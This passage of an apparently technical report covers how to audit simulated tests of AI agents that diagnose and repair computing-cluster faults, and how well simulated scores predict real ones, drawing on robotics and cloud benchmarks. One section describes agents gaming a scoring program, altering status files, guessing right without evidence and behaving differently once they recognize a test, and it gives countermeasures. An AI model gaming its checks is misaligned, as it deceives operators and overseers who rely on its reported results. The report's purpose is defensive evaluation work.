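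A list of permitted answers also gives agents information. In another experiment, a language model wrote diagnosis rules from the names of the possible faults and metrics, without seeing any measurements. With these rules, an agent's success rate rose from 14.1% to 19.2%. The gain was only four cases and could be chance, but any tester can run the same check. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, the snapshot benchmark described earlier, Wang and colleagues also give agents the permitted component names and fault types. This makes scoring simple, but agents then answer a multiple-choice question instead of carrying out an open investigation.

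### Correct answers without evidence

An agent that picks its answer from a list can be right without investigating. Wang and colleagues therefore recorded which facts an agent needs to establish for each of their 754 incidents. In one example, customers can't pay for train tickets because a database rejects new data. An agent that investigates properly starts at the payment service, finds that it depends on the order service, and reads the order service's logs, which show the rejected writes. The scoring allows agents to collect the facts in different orders and accepts alternative evidence for the same fact.

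The best of eleven language models tested on two cloud applications correctly named both the component and the type of fault in 78% of cases on one application and 68% on the other. GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% and 29.4% of all cases, respectively. Its accuracy was no higher than the best model's, so at least 42% of its correct diagnoses on each application lacked complete evidence.

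Not all of the 42% were necessarily guesses. An experienced engineer may recognize a familiar fault from two readings and skip the third, and the testers' choice of necessary facts is partly a matter of judgement. But some agents gave the right answer without tracing the failure to the affected service or running the checks needed to confirm the cause. On a real cluster, such an agent might restart the wrong machine when a different fault produced the same first symptoms.

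Accuracy also failed to distinguish some agents that worked very differently. When Wang and colleagues put the same language model into several agent designs, the designs were about equally accurate but differed substantially in cost and in how often their evidence was complete. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for failures in data systems, flags correct but unsupported answers as lucky guesses. It also reports that on OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark that checks the causal steps as well as the final answer, many correct identifications had no grounding in the evidence.

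For an operator, the share of incidents with both a correct answer and complete evidence is probably a more cautious forecast than ordinary accuracy. It can be too strict for agents that take legitimate shortcuts, so testers should report both figures.

### Agents that recognize a test or game its scorer

A capable agent may recognize from its artificial surroundings that it is being tested. Its score then shows how it behaves during tests, and it may be more or less careful on a real cluster. An agent may also satisfy the scoring program without repairing the fault. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases in which AI systems found solutions that surprised their developers, including many that exploited a reward or broke an intended limit. They conclude that large general-purpose models have not ended such behaviour and can make it worse. Their collection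 shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs, because they chose the cases for being surprising.

Testers can give an agent fewer chances to exploit the simulator by keeping the answers and the scoring program out of reach and by measuring the result independently. For example, they can time the training job from outside the cluster instead of trusting a status file that the agent could have changed.

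Testers also have to decide how to score runs where the agent games the test. In an invented example, agent A honestly solves 60 of 100 incidents, fails 25, and games the scorer in the other 15. Agent B honestly solves 68 and fails 32. If the gamed runs count as successes, agent A leads by 75% to 68%. If they count as failures, it trails by 60% to 68%. If they are left out, agent A has 60 successes in 85 runs, or 71%, and leads again.

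An operator should count gamed runs as failures, because none of them would have repaired a real cluster. Leaving them out assumes that agent A would have solved those incidents as often as the rest, but it may have gamed the test when it was stuck. A report should also give the number of gamed runs, since an operator may reject an agent that games tests even if it scores highest with those runs counted as failures.

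### An audit procedure

The table lists eight checks, with the cheapest ones near the top. A tester can run the first two before choosing any agents.

| Check | What the tester does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Starts each incident and scores it without an agent | Some incidents count as solved |
| Known repair | Has an engineer or script apply the correct repair | Some incidents still count as failed |
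| Fixed rules | Runs a few simple alarm rules | The rules score nearly as well as the agents |
| No telemetry | Gives an agent the task text but no readings | The agent does better than guessing |
| New names | Renames servers, jobs and services everywhere | An agent's score changes |
| Impossible states | Compares the readings with each other | Two readings can't both be true |
| Second simulator | Reproduces the same incident in another way | The outcomes differ |
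| Transcripts | Reads what the agents did | An agent succeeds without evidence or a real repair |

A policy that does nothing can score well. Singh trained policies in nine versions of the learned simulator, seven with little or moderate damage and two with heavy damage. The policies from the two heavily damaged versions stood still and never fell, and they ranked third and fourth on the original measure of success. Singh then replaced that measure with one for following the commanded speed, on which standing still scored 0.069 and the developers' policy scored 0.942. On a cluster, running an agent that does nothing exposes faults that disappear by themselves and success checks that a broken job can pass.

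Testers can also find simulator artifacts by checking whether a known repair for an incident fails. The robot benchmark that Zhou and colleagues audited runs a scripted demonstration before each episode and skips the starting position if the script fails. On the task with the can and basket, it skipped 22 positions. The simulator had thrown the can out in 16 of them, and 13 succeeded once the researchers limited the separation speed. Skipping failed demonstrations had hidden evidence of the artifact. If a known repair can't solve an incident, a cluster tester should investigate before removing the incident.

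Testing a simulator with a policy that already works can reveal errors that ordinary accuracy checks miss. One of Singh's new networks predicted the robot's movements better than the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. Yet the developers' walking policy fell in 39% of the episodes predicted by the new network and in none of those predicted by the released one. Similarly, an engineer could work through several incidents in a simulated cluster with the usual commands and note every response that seems wrong.

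Testers can run a fixed-rule program, such as the simple diagnosis program of Fang and colleagues, to find out how much of the score requires investigation. The comparison is most informative when the rules lose despite having an advantage. Kadian and colleagues gave a wall-following rule a full map of each building and perfect control of the robot. It scored 0.46 for route length, compared with 0.59 for a trained policy that had only a depth camera and its own position. On routes longer than ten metres, the rule scored 0.05 and the policy 0.23. The rule's overall score came mostly from short routes, so testers should also compare results by difficulty.

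The test without telemetry measures how much the task text reveals about the fault. Suppose a library has 200 incidents, with faults spread evenly over ten components. Guessing would give 20 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. If an agent without telemetry gets 38 right, the text almost certainly contains a clue. If the faults are not evenly spread, the tester should compare the agent with a program that always names the most common answer. To find the clue, the tester can then remove one item at a time from the text, such as the number of causes or the list of permitted answers.

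When renaming components, the tester must change the names in manuals and incident notes as well as in the telemetry. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) rewrote its background documents for a similar check that removed identifying details. In an invented example, renaming turns 14 correct answers into wrong ones and 3 wrong answers into correct ones. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one of every 80 such tests.

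A program can check for impossible states by comparing readings that depend on each other. For example, a job can't make progress on a server that is powered off, and a network switch can't keep delivering more data than it receives unless it is copying messages. A repair can't take effect before the agent makes it. Zhou and colleagues took this approach when they compared an object's speed with the speed that gravity or the robot could give it. On the task with the can and basket, people confirmed 37 of 40 flagged events as physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the checked flags were real artifacts, so a person should review a sample before anyone corrects the scores.

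Developers of self-driving cars also compare simulators with each other. *Two is Better Than One* describes generating driving tests in two general-purpose simulators, called digital siblings, running each simulator's tests in the other, and combining the results. Later work on simulator ensembles searches for scenarios in which the car fails in several simulators. Stocco (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that such failures are more likely to be valid. To save time, a program can use earlier paired results to predict when a fast simulator's result will match a detailed one's, and run the detailed simulator only when the prediction is uncertain.

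A cluster tester could present the same fault in a snapshot and on a small live system, or inject it with two different tools. If an agent diagnoses a bad link in one version and misses it in the other, the tester should look for missing readings, traces left by the tools and differences in timing. Matching results don't rule out an artifact, because both versions may share a mistake. For example, if two simulators each restart a job in five seconds, restarting will look harmless in both, even if it takes much longer on a real cluster.

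Transcripts can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to test for. The tester should read successes as well as failures, starting with runs that were unusually fast or used very few readings, and add a random sample. If 30 randomly chosen successes show no sign of an exploit, up to about 10% of all successes could still involve one, at 95% confidence. A second language model can sort more transcripts, but people should check a sample of those it labels clean.

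When the audit finds an artifact, repairing the simulator and rerunning every agent is usually better than adjusting the old scores, because adjusting them means assuming what the agents would have done without the artifact. The tester should then repeat the audit, since agents may find another shortcut once the first is closed. In hide-and-seek, the seekers started riding boxes only after the hiders had locked away the ramps.

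## Measuring whether simulated scores predict real ones

Even after an audit has removed the known artifacts, a tester has to run some of the same agents in simulation and on real hardware to find out whether the simulated scores hold. Kadian and colleagues could see how badly wall-sliding distorted their simulator's scores only because they had real scores for the same nine policies. There are several ways to measure agreement, and a simulator can do well on one and badly on another.

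### Four measures of agreement

Suppose a tester has a simulated success rate Sᵢ and a real success rate Rᵢ for each of N agents. The simplest measure is the mean bias, which is the level gap averaged over the agents:

mean bias = (1/N) × sum of (Sᵢ − Rᵢ)

A positive value means the simulator is too easy on average. But errors in opposite directions cancel, as they nearly did for the model car's camera network.

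Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. With S̄ and R̄ as the average simulated and real scores, the formula is:

r = sum of (Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[sum of (Sᵢ − S̄)² × sum of (Rᵢ − R̄)²]

The Pearson correlation between agents' simulated and real scores is 1 if the plotted scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if they show no linear relation. It ignores how far the simulated scores are above or below the real ones overall, and it is unstable when the agents' real scores are close together.

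Spearman correlation, ρ, is the Pearson correlation of the agents' ranks. If there are no ties, and dᵢ is the difference between agent i's simulated and real rank, it simplifies to:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of dᵢ²) / (N(N² − 1))

Spearman's ρ depends only on rank order, so swapping two neighbouring agents in the ranking lowers it by the same amount whether their real success rates differ by one percentage point or by forty.

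Li, Hsu and colleagues dealt with that problem in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). The paper introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot set-ups, and used a measure called mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

MMRV = (1/N) × sum over i of [largest value over j of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × Vᵢⱼ]

Vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator and the real system put agents i and j in different orders, and 0 otherwise. For each agent, the tester takes the largest difference in real score between it and any agent it was misordered with, then averages these differences across all agents to get the MMRV. A low MMRV is good, but it may only mean that the agents have similar real scores, so that any misordering would add little to it. Like the two correlations, MMRV doesn't measure whether simulated scores are too high or too low overall.

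### A worked example

In this invented example, four agents have run both on a simulated cluster and on a real one.

| Agent | Simulated score | Real score | Level gap | Largest misordered difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |

The average scores are 0.625 and 0.3625, so the mean bias is 0.26. For Pearson correlation, the products of the deviations sum to 0.0888 and the squared deviations sum to 0.0875 and 0.1119, so r = 0.90. Only A and B swap ranks, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60, or 0.80. The MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.05.

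The simulation ranks the agents almost correctly but greatly overstates their success rates. A buyer who picked the agent with the highest simulated score would get one that solves 45% of real incidents when another solves 55%. An operator who required a 70% success rate would do worse, because two agents appear to qualify in simulation but none does on real incidents. Subtracting the mean bias from every score wouldn't help the buyer, because A would still wrongly rank above B, at 54% to 44%.

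Four agents are also too few to support a strong conclusion. Without D, the weakest agent, both correlations fall to 0.50, so most of the apparent agreement came from the easy task of telling D from the rest. Four agents can be ranked in 24 orders, 4 of which give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.80, so a simulator that ranked agents at random would do this well one time in six. The usual 95% confidence interval for a Pearson correlation of 0.90 from four pairs runs from about −0.46 to nearly 1.

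The real scores are uncertain too. If each score came from 20 runs, the 10-point difference between A and B has a standard error of 16 points. Even if B really is 10 points better, about one in five repeats of the experiment would put A ahead. The simulator's one ranking error could therefore be due to chance in the real runs.

### Five robot policies on three simulators

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) applies these measures to robot arms controlled by vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The researchers ran five such policies, three from the π₀ family and two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T, on nine tabletop tasks such as moving, turning and opening things. They built or selected matching tasks in the simulators VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM.

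The study tested the policies under four kinds of change: a different appearance (blur, contrast or lighting), a different layout, a reworded instruction, and unfamiliar objects. Each policy attempted each task under each change 20 times in simulation and 5 times on the real arm. In all, the study used 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The table gives the Spearman correlation for each kind of change, followed by the averages of all three measures.

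| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average ρ | Average r | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 |

REALM has the best averages, but it isn't best for every type of change. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies exactly right when the instructions changed, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the appearance changed. SIMPLER was the best of the three for appearance and the worst for the other two changes it covered. SIMPLER's averages cover only three of the four types of change, and it lacked two of the nine tasks. On the three shared types, REALM still averages 0.70 and VLA-Arena 0.60, so the simulators stay in the same order.

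SIMPLER's low score is consistent with *POLARIS*, in which Jain, Zhang and colleagues note that SIMPLER's scores correlate poorly with real results for recent general-purpose policies. Most of those policies use a camera that moves with the robot's wrist, and SIMPLER can't supply that camera's view because it pastes in the background from real photographs.

These correlations are rough. Each policy had about 45 real runs per type of change (nine tasks with five runs each), so the difference between two policies with middling scores has a standard error of about 10 points. Two random orderings of five policies would reach a correlation of 0.70 or more about one time in nine. The averages are stronger evidence than any one cell, but they are not four times as strong because the same five policies appear in every column.

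The researchers also checked whether the difference between simulators came from small mismatches in the tasks. They took the task with the poorest match, putting a banana in a box, and replaced the banana in REALM with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber. The success rates changed but the order of the policies did not. They conclude that the realism of the simulator matters more than the choice of object. However, they did not vary the realism, so their test supports only the claim that the choice of object matters little, and only for this task.

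### Failing in the same way as on the real robot

A simulator may rank policies correctly even though they fail for different reasons than in reality. To check for this, the researchers calculated how much each type of change hurt each policy, relative to the other types:

sensitivity = (best success rate − success rate under this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate)

Each policy's sensitivities are scaled between its own best and worst success rates across the types of change. If a policy succeeds in 60% of runs with a new appearance, 50% with new wording, 40% with a new layout and 20% with new objects, its sensitivities are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. This scaling removes the overall success rate, so a simulator in which everything is too hard can still score well. It also exaggerates trivial differences, because a policy whose four success rates range from 58% to 60% still gets a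 0 and a 1.

The averages over the five policies were:

| System | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced every policy's performance the most. REALM reproduced this result, but in VLA-Arena a new layout caused the largest drop for every policy. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on layouts first and neglected unfamiliar objects, the larger weakness on the real robot.

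REALM was also the best of the three simulators at ranking policies, and simulators with more realistic failure patterns tended to rank them more accurately. The researchers conclude that a good simulator should make policies fail as they do in reality. This is sensible, but three simulators are weak evidence of a general relationship. Failure realism and ranking accuracy are also calculated from the same success rates, so an error in those rates would distort both. The sensitivity profile is probably more useful for finding what to fix in a simulator than for predicting how well it ranks policies.

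For a simulated cluster, the types of change could be background noise, missing telemetry, a larger cluster and an unfamiliar fault. If missing telemetry barely affects agents in the simulator but hurts them most on the real cluster, the simulator probably removes the wrong readings.

### Light and heavy fine-tuning

A policy trained on real camera images may do badly in a simulator just because the simulated images look different. The simulated score then reflects both the policy's ability and its unfamiliarity with the simulator. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the five policies (trained them a little further) on a small number of demonstrations recorded in REALM.

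| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average Spearman correlation | 0.700 | 0.875 |
| Average Pearson correlation | 0.785 | 0.878 |
| Average MMRV | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Average error in sensitivity | 0.110 | 0.041 |

Some policies got worse at some tasks, such as stacking a cube, even as their simulated scores became better predictors of real ones. The purpose was to make the simulated scores informative, which did not require raising them.

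Fine-tuning on five demonstrations per task improved several measures, and ten gave the best agreement overall. With twenty, the ranking was still reasonable, but the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning. The researchers think the policies had memorized the simulated tasks and stopped reacting to changes such as new wording. They compared every amount of fine-tuning against the same real runs, so the agreement with ten demonstrations would probably be slightly worse on new runs.

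Jain and colleagues found the same pattern with a different simulator, which they built from short videos of real rooms. They fine-tuned five policies on about 350 simulated demonstrations for 1,000 training steps, and the correlation between simulated and real scores fell when they trained for too long. None of the demonstrations came from the rooms or tasks used for testing. Adding demonstrations from the test rooms made little difference, which suggests fine-tuning was adapting the policies to the simulated images rather than teaching them the test tasks.

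The comparison used simulated scores from the fine-tuned policies and real scores from the originals. This is legitimate as long as every policy gets the same treatment. A cluster tester could similarly give every agent the same short guide to the simulator's commands and log formats, since a failure caused by an unusual command name doesn't measure an agent's skill at diagnosis. The guide should contain no solved incidents. Giving agents hundreds of practice incidents in the same simulator would be equivalent to heavy fine-tuning and could hide the weaknesses the test is supposed to find.

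### High correlations from few policies or one

*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a robot's workspace from a video and compared three policies on two tasks, both in the reconstruction and on the real arm. The policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real arm for both tasks, so the MMRV was zero, and the Pearson correlations were 0.98 and 0.99. Simulated success was still 7 to 14 points below real success, except for one weak policy whose scores matched.

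The simulator underestimated real performance, which is unusual. A pessimistic simulator is safer for deciding whether to switch a system on, but it may lead an operator to reject a policy that would have been good enough. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because with only three pairs of scores, a correlation of at least 0.98 would appear about one time in sixteen even if simulated and real scores were unrelated. Each success rate also came from only 15 trials, so one trial changes the rate by nearly 7 percentage points, and the smallest gap equals one trial.

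X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a different comparison, between one policy's simulated and real results on eight tasks. The company trained the policy only on real demonstrations and copied the real scene by hand in its simulator. On five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, the simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.96. Adding the three precision tasks lowered it to 0.74. For a score that gives credit for partial progress, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.84, and the company's summary quotes the 0.84.

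The company's recordings show why. The real robot picked up a spoon on the first attempt and put it in a bowl every time. In simulation it succeeded in 80% of runs, but nearly every run took many attempts to pick up the spoon, about ten in one example. The policy could make up for the simulator's inaccuracies by trying again. It couldn't do this when placing a pair of glasses on a shelf, because a clumsy placement could fold the legs of the glasses and leave the robot in a situation it had never seen. It placed the glasses successfully in 70% of real runs and in none of the simulated ones.

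Some cluster tasks allow retries and others don't. An agent that restarts the wrong service can often try again, so its simulated success rate may match the real one even if it needs far more attempts in one system than in the other. An agent that deletes the only good checkpoint can't get it back. Testers should compare the number of attempts as well as the final result, and they should include faults where a wrong first step can't be undone.

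X Square Robot's main comparison also had only one policy, so its figures can't show whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. A correlation across tasks shows whether the same tasks are hard in simulation and on the real robot. The invented example below has two agents and three classes of fault.

| Fault class | Agent A, simulated | Agent A, real | Agent B, simulated | Agent B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
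| Crashed program | 90% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Broken network link | 60% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Slow GPU | 30% | 20% | 25% | 30% |

Across fault classes, each agent's simulated and real scores have a Pearson correlation of exactly 1, and pooling all six pairs gives 0.95. Yet in every class, A scores higher in the simulator and B scores higher on the real cluster. Readers should therefore check what each point represents before relying on a correlation. Choosing between agents requires a correlation across agents on the same faults.

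### Valid for success, invalid for safety

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, measured both success and safety. Their benchmark has household tasks with separate safety rules, so a robot can complete a task by putting a cup where it belongs but break a rule by knocking over a bowl on the way. They tested three policies in four matched settings, running each policy 30 times in simulation and 30 times in the real world per setting. Two settings involved picking an object out of clutter and two opening a drawer.

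| Measure | Pearson correlation between simulation and reality |
|---|---|
| Completed the task | 0.91 |
| Completed the task without breaking a rule | 0.88 |
| Broke a rule | 0.09 |

The simulator ranked the three policies correctly on safe completion in all four settings, but only two of its six clear orderings on rule-breaking held on the real robot. Some unsafe behaviour did recur, such as one GR00T policy knocking an object over before opening the drawer, but the frequency of such accidents in simulation did not predict their frequency in reality.

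The twelve points come from only three policies, so the 0.91 partly reflects which settings were hard, as in the pooled example above. The 0.09 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.6 even if the twelve points were independent. A moderate relationship is possible, but an operator couldn't rely on it.

Several things could explain the difference between the measures. Completing a task depends mainly on finding the right object and moving it to the right place. Whether a neighbouring bowl topples depends on exact contacts and friction, which simulators often get wrong. A program with access to exact positions detected violations in simulation, while a person judged them on the real robot. The simulated and real scenes were also only roughly alike. A measure that hardly varies can't correlate well with anything, and in the benchmark's standard clutter tasks no policy ever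 broke a rule in simulation.

Peng, Wang and colleagues draw attention to one more complication, which matters a great deal for clusters. A robot that never touches anything breaks no rules. They therefore split the violation rate into two factors:

violation rate = share of runs in which the robot touches a relevant object × violation rate in those runs

Fine-tuning lowered the second factor for a policy called π₀, making it safer when it acted, but its overall violation rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8% because it acted much more often. Two errors in a simulator can also cancel out. If simulated agents act half as often as they would in reality and do twice as much damage when they act, the overall rate will be correct even though both factors are wrong.

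On a cluster, the equivalent is the share of incidents in which the agent attempts a repair, multiplied by the share of those attempts that do harm. Suppose an agent in a simulator attempts repairs in 40% of incidents and harms another job in 5% of those attempts, so it does harm in 2% of incidents. With better telemetry on the real cluster, it might attempt repairs in 90% of incidents. It would then do harm in 4.5% of incidents, even if each attempt were no riskier than before.

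Each measure depends on different parts of the simulated cluster. Correct diagnosis depends mostly on the telemetry. Successful repair also depends on how the system responds to commands, and harm depends on the access rules and on whether there are other jobs to damage. A simulator with realistic logs but no other jobs might predict diagnosis very well and still show no harm from any agent. Testers need to check each measure separately, because a simulator that predicts one well may not predict the others.

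### Choosing agents for a calibration test

A calibration test pairs each simulated run with a run on the real system, using the same agent and incident, to determine what the simulator's scores can be used for. The parts of the design below come from the robot studies, but the numbers for clusters are estimates because none of those studies used a cluster.

Testing more agents narrows the confidence interval around a correlation. If the measured Pearson correlation is 0.90, the 95% interval starts at about −0.45 with four agents, 0.53 with eight and 0.67 with twelve. Eight agents is a reasonable minimum for a simulator that will be used to choose between agents.

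Most of the eight agents should be about as capable as the ones the tester will later compare, because a single very weak agent can raise the correlation, as agent D did in the worked example. The tester should include programs that do nothing or follow fixed rules in the audit but exclude them from the correlation.

The agents should also differ in their underlying models and designs, because a simulator can suit one kind of agent better than another. Jain and colleagues found that the performance of one of their five policies dropped much more in simulation than that of the rest, possibly because its starting model had never been trained on robot data. If all eight agents use the same language model, the result may not hold for a ninth agent that uses a different one.

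### How many paired runs

Robot researchers run each test more often in simulation than on real robots because simulated runs cost less. Jain and colleagues ran each of five policies 50 times in simulation and 20 times on real robots in each of six settings, for 600 real runs in all. A cluster tester might choose 50 incidents that cover the important fault classes and have each agent attempt each incident once on the real cluster and five times in simulation.

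Because all the agents face the same 50 incidents, the tester can compare them incident by incident. Suppose two agents get different results on 30% of the incidents, one succeeding and the other failing. The difference between their real success rates is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so 50 incidents are enough to confirm a 20-point lead, but confirming a 10-point lead takes about 110.

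Testing eight agents on 50 incidents takes 400 real runs, or 200 hours at half an hour each. At Amazon's price, those hours cost about $76,000 on 64 GPUs and $1.2 million on 1,024. A tester can therefore do most of the runs on a small real cluster and use the large one only for a few faults that depend on size, such as congestion. For the runs on the small cluster, the simulator should imitate that cluster, because otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of size with the effect of simulation.

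The same program should score the simulated and real runs in every pair. If a person has to judge a real run, they shouldn't know the simulated result. The tester should adjust the simulator using other incidents, since a simulator tuned to match 50 incidents will naturally agree with them.

Jain and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew 50 runs at random from their data, allowing repeats, recalculated the correlation, and did this 500 times. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of runs. To account for the limited number of agents too, the tester should also draw the agents at random, or at least leave each one out in turn and see how much the correlation changes.

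### When to stop using the simulator

The tester should write down the stopping rules before the first real run, and set the margins according to how serious a mistake would be. The margins in this table are examples.

| Use of the simulator | Measure to compare | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between agents | Real success of the simulator's top agent and of the best real agent | The top simulated agent is more than 5 points worse |
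| Deciding whether an agent is good enough | Level gap for each agent and fault class | Any gap is above 10 points |
| Judging the risk of harm | Share of incidents with an attempted repair, and harm per attempt | A real run shows a kind of harm that the simulator can't produce |
| Finding weaknesses to work on | Sensitivity to noise, missing readings and new faults | The most damaging condition differs |
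| Estimating lost GPU time | Restarts and minutes per incident | The order of the agents changes |

The first row uses the loss from choosing the wrong agent because it is easier to act on than a correlation. MMRV and Spearman correlation belong beside it in the report, since the simulation may rank the best agent first by luck while ranking the rest in the wrong order.

A measured difference can fall on either side of its margin by chance. If its whole 95% interval is within the margin, the simulator passes. If the whole interval is beyond the margin, the tester should stop using the simulator for that purpose. If the interval crosses the margin, the tester needs more paired runs. Until those are done, the simulator may be acceptable for choosing which agents to test next, but an undecided result on harm should count as a failure.

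In the worked example, the agent that scored highest in simulation had a real success rate 10 points below the best agent's. With 50 paired incidents, the interval around that loss would be roughly −5 to 25 points, too wide to show whether the simulator is good enough for choosing agents. It is clearly not good enough for deciding whether an agent meets a required success rate, because agent A's level gap was 35 points and the uncertainty in its real success rate of 45% would be only about 14 points. The tester could have used the paired runs to correct the simulated scores if the level gaps had been similar for all four agents, but they ranged from 15 to 35 points.

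A simulator whose scores predict real ones can stop doing so as the agents improve. Jain and colleagues tested their five policies on LIBERO, an older robot benchmark, and nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, though their performance on real robots ranged from poor to strong. Once most agents solve nearly everything in a simulated cluster, small differences in their scores are poor predictors of performance on the real cluster, and the tester needs harder incidents and a new set of paired runs.

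## Evidence on transfer from injected faults to real incidents

No one seems to have published a comparison of the same agents on injected and real faults in multi-node training jobs, and running one is expensive. The nearest evidence comes from data pipelines, cloud services, a production database and GPU servers, and it helps operators judge how large a gap to expect.

### Arguments for and against a gap

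Agents may do worse on real incidents than on injected faults for several reasons. Testers usually inject one fault with one clear cause, while a real incident may have several causes, along with coincidences that look like causes. The test system is also small, and the agent can read all the data the testers collected, with no access restrictions on logs. Finally, developers may have tuned the agent on similar test environments, which would make it perform better there than elsewhere.

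Two differences from robotics suggest that the gap may be smaller for agents tested on simulated clusters. A robot simulator has to imitate friction and light with equations, but a simulated cluster can run the same job scheduler, communication library and monitoring programs as the real one, and so produce the same log messages. Also, many robot policies were trained entirely in one simulator, while a general-purpose language model was trained on text about many systems, so there is no particular reason for it to depend on the quirks of one test cluster.

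Both sides may be right, but about different measures. Clean faults and complete access probably help every agent, which would make scores too high but could leave the ranking intact. Tuning helps only the agents that received it, so it is more likely to make the ranking wrong.

### Clean faults and messy incidents

Testers often make injected faults clean on purpose. For *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026) prepared 400 failures on a demonstration shop. They used Chaos Mesh, the injection tool that some agents blamed in ITBench-AA, and labeled each failure with one of 18 fault types. They injected every scenario several times before accepting it. Three engineers then checked the evidence independently, and a fourth settled their disagreements.

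This procedure makes the answers reliable, but it favours faults that look the same every time. The failures were used in a competition with 561 teams. Cai and colleagues call this real-world validation, but all 400 faults were artificial. Readers should therefore check where the faults came from before treating such a label as evidence of transfer.

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, recount a messier incident at a large cloud provider. A service slowed down, and the engineer on call saw that active database sessions had dropped from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that repairing it hadn't helped. The number of sessions fluctuates under load, and the real cause was a container whose processor use had jumped from 1.6% to 98%.

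A test with one injected fault and a quiet background contains no false clue of this kind. SREGym tries to supply some by adding background noise, which lowered every agent's overall score. We can't tell from one incident how common such clues are, but the one here misled an experienced engineer, so it would probably mislead some agents too.

### Injected faults and users' own mistakes

*DataTrace*, the benchmark for failures in data systems, includes the closest thing to a direct comparison of injected faults and real incidents. Its agents investigate data pipelines, which turn raw records into tables and then into business reports. The researchers usually break a working pipeline on purpose, for example by renaming a column or joining two tables on the wrong key. They then give the agent the symptom, such as a wrong revenue figure, and the agent has to name the faulty component.

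The real cases come from database users who reported that their own queries had given wrong answers. Each case places one faulty query in the reporting step of an otherwise healthy pipeline. One user wanted cards that met three of four criteria, but the query returned only cards that met all four. In such a case no program crashes and no test fails, so the agent has to compare the query with what the user asked for.

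In the first comparison, each of three OpenAI models had 86 runs on injected faults and 20 on users' mistakes. In the second, each of three newer models had 128 runs on injected faults and 39 or 40 on users' mistakes. The level gap here is the score on injected faults minus the score on users' mistakes.

| Comparison | Model | Injected faults | Users' mistakes | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5 | 43% | 70% | −27 points |
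| First | GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% | −26 |
| First | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% | 1 |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% | −28.6 |
| Second | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% | 36.4 |
| Second | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0% | 19.5 |

The models ranked in the same order both times, even though the injected faults and the users' mistakes in the first comparison had no fault family in common. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because three models fall into the right order by chance one time in six. GPT-5 solved 14 of its 20 runs on users' mistakes and GPT-5 mini solved 9, a difference that chance could easily produce. DeepSeek solved 2 of 40 and Gemini none, practically a tie. The results show that injected faults can separate a strong model from a weak one, but not that they can rank models of similar ability.

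The absolute scores did not transfer to users' mistakes. DeepSeek's 41% would have predicted about 17 solved out of the 40. Subtracting a fixed number of points would not have corrected the scores, because the gap ranged from about −29 to 36 points.

Part of this may come from how the researchers rebuilt the real cases. The faulty component was always the report that contained the user's query, so a program that always named the report would score 100%. A model that tends to look there first will get nearly every case right, while one that looks for bad data further upstream will get nearly every case wrong. The fixed-rule check from the audit procedure would detect this.

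The agents also worked in pipelines the researchers had built in both halves of the comparison. Only the mistakes were real, so the comparison can't show what happens when an agent moves to a larger, less orderly system.

### Problems that small systems don't have

*From Detection to Recovery* documents a problem that appeared only at scale on a real training cluster of 63 servers with eight GPUs each. When jobs used about 60 of the servers, access to shared storage became a bottleneck, which tests on two to four servers had not revealed. The engineers had to combine evidence from several teams to diagnose it. An agent tested only on a four-server cluster would never encounter this fault, even if that cluster ran the same software as the real one.

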